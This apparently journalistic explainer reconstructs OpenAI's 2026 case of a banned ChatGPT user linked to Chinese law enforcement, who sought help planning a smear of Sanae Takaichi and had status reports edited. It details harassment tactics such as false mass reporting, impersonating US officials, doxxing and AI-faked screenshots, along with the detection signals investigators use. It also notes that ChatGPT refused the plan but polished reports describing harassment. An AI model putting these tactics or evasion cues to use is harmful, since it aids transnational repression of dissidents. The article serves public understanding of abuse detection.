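# How a Chinese official's ChatGPT work diary let OpenAI reconstruct a covert operation

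## What happened, and who was involved?

In February 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that it had banned a user whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against Chinese dissidents and foreign politicians. The user had also asked for help planning one of these campaigns, an attempt to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but ChatGPT had refused. OpenAI's investigators found that some of the user's text matched public posts, accounts and websites. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI's report, describes the matches.

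### Timeline

The dates up to November 2025 come from that report. The publication date comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | The user asks ChatGPT to help plan an operation against Takaichi, who has publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refuses, and the user pauses. |
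| 27 October 2025 | A new YouTube channel appears and posts a video attacking Takaichi. On the same day an account on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, posts cartoons mocking her. |
| End of October 2025 | The user comes back with a status report on what is plainly the same campaign and asks ChatGPT to polish it. |
| November 2025 | More accounts post the same memes. Some also attack Takaichi for suggesting that Japan could offer military help if China attacked Taiwan. |
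| 28–30 November 2025 | OpenAI's investigators record view counts on the campaign's videos and check whether the dissidents' accounts named in the status reports still work. |
| 25 February 2026 | OpenAI publishes the case. |
| 26–27 February 2026 | China's Foreign Ministry rejects the accusation. |

Takaichi was not yet prime minister when the user made the first request, although most headlines give her that title. The request came in the days before her election, according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore. The report does not date the ban, so it is unclear how long the account stayed open after October.

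On 26 February, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that she was not familiar with the matter and saw no basis for the accusation. The next day, she dismissed the allegations as groundless, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026).

### The user

OpenAI describes the person as "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". The report gives no name, rank or unit. The user wrote about teams in their own province, which the report does not name. OpenAI's phrase could describe a serving police officer, but it could also plausibly describe a civilian employee or a contractor. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) exposed another covert operation from China, and at a public event that OpenAI (2026) recorded, the investigator Albert Zhang said that a private technology company working for provincial government bodies was probably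 behind it.

Much of the press described the case less carefully than OpenAI did. Lyngaas's CNN story, *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, called the user an official who used ChatGPT "like a diary", and other outlets repeated at least the word "official". OpenAI's report does not call the user an official or the texts a diary. "Diary" is probably the more misleading word, because people keep diaries for themselves, whereas a status report normally goes to a superior, which gives its writer some reason to make the work look good. According to OpenAI, the user wanted help drafting a plan that included posting negative comments about Takaichi, but Adnkronos reported that the user asked ChatGPT itself to post them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) kept to the company's wording.

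OpenAI's list of places where it offers ChatGPT leaves out mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, as ABC News' *Hong Kong is testing out its own ChatGPT-style tool* noted in 2024. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* warns that the company may block accounts that connect from unlisted places. The Chinese authorities have also long blocked the app. Chinese developers got around both blocks by using the API, which lets other software use OpenAI's models, until the company closed that route in July 2024, as GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* reported. OpenAI's report does not explain how this user got access, or why the user took confidential paperwork to an American service when, by the user's own account, teams in the province were trying out Chinese models on their own machines.

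### The investigators

The case came from OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, or I2. Ben Nimmo, its principal investigator, explained at OpenAI's June 2026 event that other teams train the models to refuse requests that are too dangerous to grant to anybody, while I2 looks for requests that are innocent from most people but harmful from a few. The team has specialists in politics, child safety, scams and terrorism.

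Nimmo gives the example of a tweet supporting an election candidate. There is nothing wrong with a voter who can't find the words asking ChatGPT to write the tweet and posting it under their own name. But if someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asks for the same tweet and posts it from a fake American account, readers mistake a foreign police force for a fellow citizen. This is an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or silence people while hiding who is behind it. The messages need not be false. Nimmo said that most of what Russian "troll farms" posted before AI was simply opinion.

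Nimmo has studied such operations for more than a decade. According to an October 2024 profile in the Sun Journal, he reported from the Baltic countries for a German news agency, became a NATO press officer in 2011, and began studying influence operations full-time after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. He helped found the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, and then became the first director of investigations at Graphika, a company that studies online networks. Facebook, now Meta, hired him in February 2021 to lead its threat investigations. He moved to OpenAI in February 2024.

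OpenAI's threat reports began that year, about three months after Nimmo arrived, with findings on operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its tools. Nimmo says the company published them because many people were speculating about how propagandists and fraudsters might use AI, but hardly anyone had information on how they did use it. By June 2026 the team had identified 61 operations. Publication is also meant to disrupt operations, since one that depends on hiding has to start again once others can recognise it. But Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, pointed out in the same profile that Nimmo works for a corporation and has "certain incentives to downplay the impact" of its products.

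To check what the banned user had written, the team used open-source investigation, which is research with publicly available material such as posts, account creation dates and news reports. *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests* (Nimmo, Eib and Tamora, 2019), a study Nimmo led at Graphika, shows how this works. In 2019 Twitter published more than 3.5 million tweets from accounts linked to the Chinese state, and Nimmo and his colleagues noticed that several of these accounts kept sharing links to one YouTube channel, Rumor Shredder. They searched YouTube for the headline of one of its videos and found seven accounts that had posted a video with the same title and pictures in late October 2018. Four had uploaded only the first two seconds, which looked like the work of a badly written program. Searches for the channel's other headlines turned up more such accounts, and searches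 for its links led back to Twitter and then to Facebook.

### What was already known of Chinese police operations

The network Nimmo and his co-authors had found, Spamouflage, was still active when OpenAI published the 2026 case. The name joins "spam" and "camouflage", because the accounts hid their political posts among cat videos, TikTok dances and landscapes. In late 2018 they mostly attacked Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire living in New York, and in June 2019 they began attacking the protesters in Hong Kong. The operators seem to have bought or hijacked many of the accounts in a hurry. One YouTube channel had drawn around 20,000 views per video with episodes of a 1970s British comedy, then posted nothing for more than two years. It returned in June 2019 with a video supporting Hong Kong's extradition law, which got 45 views.

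Nimmo and colleagues judged that the network served to support the Chinese government and discredit its critics, but they could not say who ran it. Open-source work can show that accounts belong together, but attributing them to a person or organisation often requires evidence that only a platform or a police force holds.

Meta, where Nimmo by then worked, published an attribution in August 2023. In *Adversarial Threat Report*, Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues (2023) announced that Meta had removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages, and traced the same operation across more than 50 platforms and forums. Groups of accounts in different parts of China posted on a schedule resembling office hours, with bursts in the mid-morning and early afternoon, Beijing time, gaps for lunch and supper, and a last burst in the evening. Groups hundreds of miles apart went online through the same proxy servers,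 often in the United States. Hundreds of accounts posted identical "personal" comments, sometimes with a serial number still attached, as if copied from a numbered list. Meta inferred from this evidence that the operators worked in many places but got their internet access and instructions from a central source.

In *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, Meta's security chief, Rosen (2023), wrote that the company had for the first time tied the activity together as one operation and linked it to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". OpenAI used the same phrase, in the singular, for the ChatGPT user. Meta's report states the link but does not describe the evidence for it, so outsiders have to take it on trust. DW quoted Nimmo, speaking for Meta, as calling the campaign the largest and most prolific covert influence operation known in the world, "though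 unsuccessful".

Nimmo had a leading part in the study that named Spamouflage, the report that attributed it, and the 2026 investigation. His experience is a reason to take the later work seriously, but the three are not independent sources. The American criminal case is a better candidate for independent evidence, since it came from the FBI and federal prosecutors and became public four months before Meta's attribution.

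In April 2023 a federal court in Brooklyn unsealed a complaint against 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. The charges were conspiracy to transmit interstate threats and conspiracy to commit interstate harassment, according to HSToday. Prosecutors described the conduct as transnational repression, a government's intimidation of its critics abroad. Nimmo used the same term for the 2026 case when he briefed reporters. "It's not just about trolling. It's industrialized," he said, according to both Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* and CNN.

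According to the Justice Department's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the officers belonged to a task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group and worked from a ministry building in Beijing. The complaint alleges that the group created thousands of fake personas on Twitter and other sites, some posing as Americans. Ministry headquarters chose the topics, which ranged from Hong Kong and Xinjiang to the murder of George Floyd and the war in Ukraine. New members received a written guide that told them how to open accounts with temporary email addresses and avoid appearing to flood a platform. Under a standing order from headquarters, the group used its accounts to send death threats to one well-known critic and to demand that American authorities arrest the critic.

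Some of the harassment took place live. Members of the group allegedly posted threats in the chat of a video meeting commemorating the Tiananmen Square massacre, and they drowned out another meeting, on countering communism, with loud music and screams. The usual harassment was pettier. In one example that Stars and Stripes (2023) took from the court documents, a Facebook user under the name Marlon Pindos, supposedly from the Philippines, posted a video in September 2021 mocking a critic in New York. Other users soon joined in, including a "Lacey Sutton" who wrote in Chinese that the man was disgusting.

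Some reports give the number of officers as 40 rather than 34. Lawfare reprinted an announcement that covered two cases. In the second, the Justice Department charged six more police officers, along with officials of China's internet regulator and a former China-based executive of an American telecommunications company. The 34 have not been tried and are presumed innocent. They remain at large, and prosecutors believe they all live in China.

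The methods in the complaint overlap a good deal with those in the ChatGPT user's status reports, as OpenAI points out, and the user's text also led to a website that the company had tied to Spamouflage in 2024. However, OpenAI does not place the user in the 912 group. The complaint concerns a unit in Beijing, while the user wrote about some 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. The complaint also alleges that the 912 group tracked its officers' performance and rewarded those who ran several fake personas without getting caught. If provincial teams worked under a similar system, they would have needed to write up their results, which may help explain why the user had reports for ChatGPT to edit.

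## What did the user write into ChatGPT?

Apart from the request for help with the campaign against Takaichi, which ChatGPT refused, the user mostly asked it to edit status reports. These were periodic and internal, at least one of them monthly, and covered operations that the user said Chinese law enforcement had carried out. They gave OpenAI's investigators more to work with than the refused request, which showed only that one person wanted to discredit one politician. The reports listed targets, methods, staff numbers and results, though every figure is the user's claim. Some of the operations dated back to 2023.

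### The refused plan and the edited reports

The request that ChatGPT refused included an outline of six elements, such as emails to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. OpenAI does not mention any attempt to reword the request. Later that month, the user returned with a status report that described a campaign already under way and needed only polishing.

OpenAI does not explain why its model refused to help with the plan but edited the reports. The most likely explanation is that the plan explicitly called for deception, whereas anyone with an office job might want help wording a report. That distinction seems weak here, because the reports described harassment and forgery, and ChatGPT had to process those descriptions to improve the prose.

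ChatGPT improved the wording of internal paperwork, and at least once the user also asked it to help draft a report. OpenAI paraphrases these texts, quotes only a few words from them and publishes none of ChatGPT's answers, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the sentences were the user's own. The campaigns' posts and images that investigators found online did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

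Lyngaas put this more strongly, writing that other tools had generated much of the network's content. OpenAI's statement covers only the material its investigators found, and they probably missed a good deal. Some of the material they found came from an AI model, since Pixiv listed four of the five cartoons mocking Takaichi as AI-generated, but OpenAI does not identify the model.

In its report, OpenAI says only that the campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. Axios attributed to OpenAI the view that the campaign had probably used Chinese models running on local machines. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* suggests that the group likely prepared the campaign with a different model. Both could be right, because the status reports mention such models. But the user already had a six-part outline before asking for any help,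 so a few colleagues could have finished it without AI.

CyberScoop also pointed out that there is evidence of only one account. OpenAI has not reported that any of the user's colleagues used ChatGPT for their own paperwork.

### Targets

The targets ranged from a future prime minister to a young woman in China. The user said police had arrested and interrogated her on suspicion of posting one pro-Taiwan tweet. Most of the targets OpenAI names are Chinese dissidents with a following on X. They include Hui Bo, Jie Lijian, Li Ying, who posts as "Teacher Li is not your teacher", and Wang Dan, a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The user also described attacks on the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders and on an X account that supports Taiwan.

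There is less evidence about the targeting of foreign politicians. OpenAI writes that the operations targeted representatives of foreign countries, and describes the whole strategy as directed at the United States, Japan, their allies and critics of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), but Takaichi is the only foreign politician it names as a target. The status reports also mention American officials, but as people for operators to impersonate.

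### Tactics

At different times the user mentioned more than 100 tactics. By the user's account these added up to complete campaigns, in which operators would identify a critic, put pressure on them, disrupt their activity and finally silence them. The user sorted the tactics by theme:

- slanting the story told about events
- spreading some posts and burying others
- discrediting the government's opponents
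- wearing opponents down, socially and mentally
- exploiting platforms

OpenAI gives examples rather than the full list, so it is hard to know how many of the 100 differ in more than name. The company more cautiously refers to "dozens" of tactics in its summary. It also does not say which theme the user filed each example under, though most are easy to place.

Influence operations commonly slant stories and spread favourable posts. These operators created fake accounts to spread the posts they favoured, and flooded conversations critical of the CCP with praise for the party. They also flooded them with irrelevant posts, which can't persuade anybody but can bury the critical ones, so that a reader looking up the topic gives up before finding them.

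Operators could make a person hard to find in much the same way. The user claimed that they had made dozens of copies of one dissident's X account so that people searching for him would find the copies first. The user also said that teams had set up accounts on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, in the names of leading dissidents in case the real people ever wanted to move there.

Operators spread negative stories and false claims about critics to damage their reputations. The user described one smear that tied three dissidents to a single sex scandal. According to the user, operators also deliberately targeted critics' mental health. They trolled critics' posts, stirred up quarrels within dissident communities and went after critics' families. One team built a website that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and another spread false news that a dissident had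 died.

The focus on exploiting platforms sets these reports apart from most accounts of online propaganda. The main method was false mass reporting, which means filing many bogus complaints so that a platform restricts or removes someone's account. In the version the user described, operators first posted abusive replies to a dissident's tweets. When he argued back, they filed thousands of complaints accusing him of breaking the platform's rules. They were counting on X's automated systems to treat so many complaints as a sign of real misconduct and downgrade the account. Provoking him gave the operators something to report, since an angry reply may well break a rule when a moderator or a program looks at it alone.

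Operators could fabricate objectionable material when a target had written none. The user suggested that, on at least one occasion, some of the complaints included AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence. One set of prompts covered ways to trigger automated enforcement on different platforms. Another update described a campaign against a single account in which operators posted hostile comments from more than 50 fake accounts, sent the account's owner terrorist images by direct message, and filed false reports.

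Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, called such methods "the weaponization of platform governance" in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, an OpenAI newsletter released with the report. Platforms built complaint systems to protect people from harassment, and automated them because no staff could read every complaint. An operator with thousands of accounts can use such a system against the people who most need its protection, even if those accounts have no audience.

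The reports also mentioned hacking dissidents' livestreams and creating websites and forums outside China. Some discussed whether operators could infiltrate and influence Western platforms, but OpenAI does not report that anyone tried to do so.

### Offline pressure and impersonation

The user repeatedly stressed combining online and offline operations, especially against critics inside China, where the police have powers that online trolls lack. Besides the young woman's arrest, the user described how officers might falsely accuse a suspect in front of the person's boss or landlord, or hang posters about the suspect in the town they came from. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether officers had done this to particular people or the user was setting out a method.

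One case combined the two kinds of operation. According to the user, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online as if the posters were authentic. The relatives would see the posters, and anyone who saw the pictures would take them as a sign of local anger at the critic. A critic living abroad would also learn that the police knew where the family lived.

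Chinese police have no power to arrest anyone in the United States, and two of the user's stories involve falsely claiming the authority of American officials. In one, Chinese operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, who apparently lived in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. Such a threat could frighten someone whose right to stay in the country was uncertain. OpenAI does not name the dissident or say whether the operators appeared in person, telephoned or wrote. The method matters because a visit would mean that China had agents working on American soil.

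In the other story, operators presented forged US county court documents to a social media platform, which OpenAI does not name, in the hope that it would take content down. OpenAI learned of this indirectly, because the user was quoting a Chinese security official's description of what the operators had done. The official added that they had not completed the attempt, but that it showed potential.

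Lyngaas put the immigration officials in his opening sentence and the forged court papers soon after. These are the most striking stories in the reports for an American reader, but both rest entirely on the user's word, and the user said the forgery had not yet achieved anything.

### Staff, accounts and AI models

According to one report that the user wanted help drafting, the user's province had 300 operators, who worked on both Chinese and foreign platforms. Other updates mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces, but OpenAI gives no figures for these and estimates that there were "at least hundreds" of operators nationwide. Nothing that OpenAI has published supports a total as high as 9,300, which would require 300 operators in each of mainland China's 31 provinces and province-level regions and cities. The user's province may have had an unusually large team, and some provinces may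 have had none. Even 300 is almost nine times the number of officers whom American prosecutors charged in 2023.

The user described tens of thousands of posts on foreign platforms and millions on Chinese networks such as WeChat, a messaging app, and Weibo, a public platform similar to X. By those figures, the Chinese posts outnumbered the foreign ones by at least twenty to one. Most of the posting seems to have addressed people in China, although US coverage of the case focused on operations abroad.

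The user said the foreign posts were spread over more than 300 platforms. Meta had traced Spamouflage to just over 50 in 2023. Either the operations had grown a great deal since then, or the user was counting many small forums and blogging sites that Meta had not looked at or did not count separately. OpenAI was again more modest in its summary, which said "scores".

The teams posted all this from thousands of accounts. According to the body of OpenAI's report, many were either fake or working under the operation's direction, though the report's summary calls them fake, as news stories generally did. The second group could include real people who posted under their own names because the operation had asked, paid or ordered them to. A platform would find these people much harder to detect than an invented person with a stolen photograph.

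The user also referred to a systematic use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing content and internal documentation. The teams seem to have relied mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, out of the developer's sight. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with three:

| Model | What it is |
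|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, released in January 2025. It works through a problem in writing before it answers. |
| Qwen2.5 | A family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released in September 2024. The smallest can run on an ordinary laptop. |
| YOLOv8 | An image-recognition model from the American company Ultralytics, released in 2023. It finds objects in pictures and video and labels them, and cannot write text. |

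OpenAI does not say how the teams tried to use each model. The two language models could handle the translation, the writing and much of the profiling. YOLOv8 is better suited to monitoring because, with suitable training, it could search thousands of images for a banned symbol or protest banner that a text search would miss.

"Experimented" is a weaker word than "used", and OpenAI could not confirm even the experiments. It found the claim consistent with its earlier reports, which had exposed users from China who wanted open-weight models to monitor social media and to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or other information. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who now teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, told Lyngaas that the report "clearly demonstrates" China's use of AI tools to enhance information operations. That is too strong for this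 case, because the only AI use OpenAI observed directly was the editing of paperwork, and most of the rest comes from the user's own descriptions.

### Results

In one update the user recorded that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI does not say whether that count excludes shares and comments from the operation's own accounts. If it includes them, even fewer posts drew that many from real people.

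The same OpenAI publication has a chapter on Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, which suggests a reason for such poor results. A user linked to Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 on an account with 827. Six tweets are a small sample, but they came from the same prompt, so the difference in views probably had more to do with the accounts than with the writing. An operation that depends on newly made fake accounts starts with almost no followers, and it has to start again whenever a platform deletes those accounts.

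OpenAI put the Rybar operation at the top of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread. It gave the Chinese operations no grade. Baker argued in OpenAI's newsletter that anyone who still measures China's influence operations by likes and retweets is missing the point, and that the case shows "institutional capacity", meaning a permanent programme with staff and provincial teams.

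She is right that likes are a poor measure for many of these tactics. A threat can work with only one reader, and a false complaint can work without anyone outside the platform seeing it. But the number of staff and accounts shows only the resources a government puts into an operation, and a large, permanent programme can still fail. The effect on the people it targeted is a better measure.

The user claimed some success. The status reports referred to dissidents who had lost followers, become less active or given up because of the harassment, and to accounts that platforms had taken down. OpenAI gives no totals, but it warns against taking the claims lightly, given the physical and psychological harassment the user also described. Some targets had clearly not given up. On 30 November 2025, Li Ying's and Hui Bo's X accounts were still active, as was the pro-Taiwan account that had received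 the terrorist images.

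## How did OpenAI find the account and link it to Chinese law enforcement?

OpenAI has not said what first drew its attention to the account, or what evidence connects the user with Chinese law enforcement. In its February report, it states the connection in a single phrase and gives no date for the ban. Press reports do not establish the timing either. Lyngaas wrote that OpenAI banned the user "after discovering the activity", while Axios reported the ban without giving the order of events. OpenAI may have closed the account early and done most of its checking afterwards, since the checks for which it gives dates all took place at the end of November.

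OpenAI did not ban the user as soon as ChatGPT refused to help with the plan against Takaichi, because the account still worked about two weeks later, when the user brought in the status report on the same campaign. The refusal may have raised an alert that sat in a queue, or investigators may have noticed it and let the user continue while they watched. OpenAI may also have been unaware of the user until a later search, or a tip from another company, turned up the account. In the same report, OpenAI credits Meta with the tip that began its investigation of "No Bell", a probably Russian operation that wrote about African politics. OpenAI does not state how any other investigation in the report began, so the lack of such a credit in the Chinese case is little evidence against a tip.

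OpenAI has sometimes published part of its evidence for who was using an account. In one case, it disclosed that the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages (OpenAI, 2025). Such an address can tie an account to known hackers regardless of what its owner types into ChatGPT. At an event OpenAI recorded in June 2026, Zhang explained that the link to provincial government in that month's case came instead from work reports the suspects had asked ChatGPT to edit.

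OpenAI may have based its February attribution on either kind of evidence, or on both. The user's reports described police work from the inside and quoted a security official, so a reader might have guessed the employer from the text alone. But if OpenAI had only the text, the link to law enforcement is one of the user's own claims, however believable.

Nimmo said at the June event that his team has to be careful about describing exactly how it detects people. That is a fair reason for withholding details of the first alert, since operators can read the reports and learn what to avoid. It is less convincing as a reason to omit the date of the ban, because the user presumably already knows it.

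### From an alert to a ban

OpenAI's staff have described in general terms how a case moves from a first alert to a ban. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that in an unrelated case of violence, an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then decided whether it had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. Nimmo's team looks for what such systems have missed.

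Finding such an account is difficult because ChatGPT has so many innocent users. With hundreds of millions of users, a filter that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce tens of thousands of false suspects. Nimmo said in June that investigators used to have to know exactly what they were looking for, such as a string of text or a particular meme. If they searched for anything that looked a bit like Spamouflage, about 99% of the results were false positives.

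Now they give a rough description of a pattern to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents look for accounts that fit, and a second round of checking, also done largely by agents, removes false positives. Zhang has Codex, an OpenAI agent built mainly for programming, search the company's data overnight for networks that match a known kind of threat. He said it has found about five possible cases by the time he has his morning coffee. He also uses Codex later in an investigation. In the June case, once he had the technology company's name, he asked Codex for a background report in English, drawn from Chinese-language sources.

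In 2024, Nimmo told Bergengruen, a reporter at Time, that he could feed material to a model and get an answer in a couple of minutes. At that time, the model sped up work that a person had started, whereas Zhang's agents propose cases themselves. It is unclear whether agents found the Chinese user, because Zhang was describing his work about eight months after the request about Takaichi.

A human investigator then takes over. Nimmo told EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's anti-disinformation project, that AI is about 100 times faster at some of the analysis he used to do by hand, but that people always verify the results. The investigator has to set out an innocent explanation, such as that the suspect is only commenting on their own country's politics, and check whether the evidence disproves it.

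The same discipline applies to working out who is behind an operation. In a talk that OpenAI recorded in October 2025, Nimmo discussed Stop News, a Russian operation that criticised Ukraine and praised Russia's role in Africa. He thinks a public-relations firm with several clients fits the evidence better than the Russian government does. Almost everything the operation produced followed the Kremlin's priorities, but it also had ChatGPT write advertising for small companies in north-western Russia and for unlicensed online gambling, which would be unusual for a government.

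The Chinese user might have been a novelist, a fantasist or a researcher working on leaked police documents. OpenAI does not describe how it ruled out these innocent explanations, though the matches it found between the user's text and obscure public posts must have helped.

Before banning anyone, investigators present the case to colleagues, explain why the activity seems to break the rules, and get internal approval. Nimmo said they check each other's work and sometimes drop a case halfway through because they find no violation. He gave no figures for dropped cases or mistaken bans, and neither he nor Zhang mentioned any outside review of these decisions.

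The effect of a ban depends on how much the operation needed the model. In 2024 OpenAI cut off an operation that had used its API to run what looked like hundreds of social media accounts, telling the model to reply to tweets as one personality after another. The accounts stopped posting for about ten weeks. When they started again, their posts no longer came from OpenAI's models, and a few months later Anthropic, a rival AI company, reported that it had banned the same operation. The ban on the Chinese user probably did much less damage, since the user had relied on ChatGPT for little more than editing.

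OpenAI also passes what it finds to other companies. Late in 2024 it told Meta about a scam centre in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT to write flirtatious comments for Facebook and other platforms. Meta removed far more accounts than OpenAI had reported and sent back clues that led to more scam centres. After a case, OpenAI's team adjusts its detection to look for whatever was new in it. OpenAI does not mention exchanging information with anyone about the Chinese user.

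### The signals

At the June event, an audience member asked which signals separate a covert campaign from ordinary political debate. Nimmo named the language of the prompts, the time zone, the subjects a user focuses on, and whatever else users tell the model about themselves. He said there were many others.

Language and working hours help show where people are. The operators in the June case wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and kept Beijing office hours, when most Americans are asleep, as Zhang pointed out. In an earlier case called "Peer Review", OpenAI judged from the volume and variety of the prompts that people were entering them by hand rather than using a program. Some users also tell the model what they do. One worker at a Cambodian scam centre asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

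Nimmo put most weight on a mismatch between the operator and the persona. Somebody in mainland China writes prompts in Chinese, and the resulting text appears on accounts that pose as Americans and post in English about a few narrow political topics. This activity looks very different from that of an American who wants help wording a tweet.

Operators can hide some of these signals, but Nimmo argues that they usually create new ones by doing so. Many people now take long dashes as a sign of AI writing, so some operators delete them by hand. If they don't put other punctuation in the gap, the sentences end up garbled, which investigators can look for. A VPN, which disguises where a user is connecting from, doesn't hide the hours that the user works.

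### "Silver Lining Playbook"

OpenAI did describe its signals in another chapter of the February report. In that case, which it called "Silver Lining Playbook", it had banned a small set of accounts that drafted emails in the name of employees of Nimbus Hub Consulting, supposedly a Hong Kong company.

The emails invited American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI thought they resembled a foreign intelligence service's approach more than a normal job offer. They presented the firm as an authority, flattered the recipient, promised good money for vaguely described work and tried to move the conversation to a video call. The users also asked where US federal offices were, and one asked for help installing FaceFusion, a program that can swap faces in live video. ChatGPT answered from public sources.

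OpenAI thought the users were probably in mainland China. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland, whereas people in Hong Kong typically use Traditional ones. They were mostly active during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs.

Each of these signals is weaker on its own than it looks. Hong Kong and Beijing share a time zone, so activity during business hours could come from either. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Hong Kong, so a genuine consultant there might well need a VPN. The characters could also be explained by the many people from the mainland who work in Hong Kong. The requests make the innocent explanation harder to believe. They included live face-swapping, which is of little use to a consultancy seeking honest advice, and one account also wrote an email as a representative of a Shanghai public-relations organisation.

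OpenAI wrote that the accounts "likely originated in China" and that the users were possibly trying to recruit Americans. It did not name a Chinese agency and could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails.

In the law-enforcement case, OpenAI named a branch of the Chinese state but published less of its evidence. It quoted a few of the user's terms in Chinese but did not mention active hours or a VPN. Even those details would have shown only that the user was probably in China. A dissident in Shanghai who uses ChatGPT after work would produce much the same signals as a police officer on a late shift, so the link to law enforcement must rest on something else.

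### Why a status report is hard to catch, and why it reveals so much

A request for a phishing email is harmful in itself, so a model can refuse it and a filter can raise an alert. When a user asks for help tidying up a report, only the pasted text describes harassment, and a journalist, a dissident preparing a complaint, or an employee of a human-rights group such as Safeguard Defenders could paste in something similar. A filter that flagged every description of police harassment might well catch more victims and researchers than police officers.

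The mismatch between operator and persona is little help here, because a Chinese police employee editing a Chinese police report is not posing as anyone. The work also creates little traffic. Nimmo pointed out that the API operation of 2024 was easier to detect because it was so big, whereas a monthly report may need only a few prompts. Investigators can search online for the exact words of a tweet that ChatGPT wrote, as they did with Rybar, but an internal report normally stays inside the organisation, so they have to search for the events it describes.

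OpenAI had met this problem before, in a case it published in October 2025. A user had asked ChatGPT to write a proposal for a tool that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. OpenAI noted that the user did not ask for help building the tool, so the company could not tell what technology the tool would use or whether the authorities had ever used it. Nimmo called the request a "very rare snapshot" of what somebody planned to do with a different model.

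But investigators who find a status report can learn far more from it than from a tweet. An operator who has ChatGPT write posts exposes those posts and perhaps the accounts that publish them. The writer of a status report has to compile everyone else's work, and a province with 300 operators may need only one person to do this. The report'sreader wants to know about staff, targets and results, which outside investigators can rarely see. Meta had only been able to infer that Spamouflage's scattered operators took instructions from a central source, whereas the ChatGPT user mentioned the teams in other provinces.

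Nimmo told reporters that the operation was unusual and "revealed a lot about China's strategy", according to Axios. The account was still in use in late October 2025, but OpenAI also learned from it about a false report of a dissident's death that had circulated more than two years earlier, in August 2023.

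## How did investigators check the campaign against Japan's prime minister?

A status report may contain a lot of boasting, so OpenAI's investigators looked for public traces of what the user had described. The campaign against Takaichi gave them the most leads. The user had shown ChatGPT a plan for the campaign and, about two weeks later, a progress report that included a phrase unusual enough to search for.

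### From the plan to the status report

The user's request followed Takaichi's public criticism of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. Khabarhub's *Digital shadows over Tokyo* (2026) adds that she spoke at a public meeting about the issue and condemned restrictions on ethnic Mongolians. The Communist Party has expanded Mandarin-only schooling in parts of the region, which critics see as an attempt to assimilate Mongolians. Human rights in Inner Mongolia are a domestic matter for China, which may help explain why someone linked to its police took an interest in a Japanese politician.

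Only one of the plan's six elements dealt with Inner Mongolia. The table shows which elements the user mentioned again in the status report and which match the public posts that OpenAI describes.

| Element of the plan | In the status report? | Matching public posts |
|---|---|---|
| Post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi | Yes | Memes, cartoons, a video and tweets |
| Criticise her stance on immigrants, and send politicians complaints from invented foreign residents | Yes | None described |
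| Use fake accounts and local internet users to create pressure over the cost of living | Yes | None described |
| Accuse her of far-right leanings | Yes | The hashtag and several memes |
| Stir up anger about US tariffs, to distract from relations with China | Yes | Memes about tariffs and Japanese farming |
| Spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia | No | None described |

By the time the user returned with the status report after ChatGPT's refusal, the operators seem to have dropped Inner Mongolia, the subject that started the campaign. OpenAI does not explain why, but praise for Inner Mongolia would have reminded Japanese readers of Takaichi's criticism and given them a strong hint about who was behind the posts.

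The status report covered the other five topics in much the same structure as the plan, and OpenAI concluded that both texts concerned the same campaign. That is a safe conclusion, but both texts came from the same user, so the overlap can't show that anyone carried out the plan. Someone who wanted to impress a superior could have turned the plan into a report without posting anything.

In the status report, the user also wrote that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support, but named none, so outsiders cannot check this claim. The user added that the operators had launched a set of hashtags, which investigators can use to search for the posts.

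### The search for the hashtag

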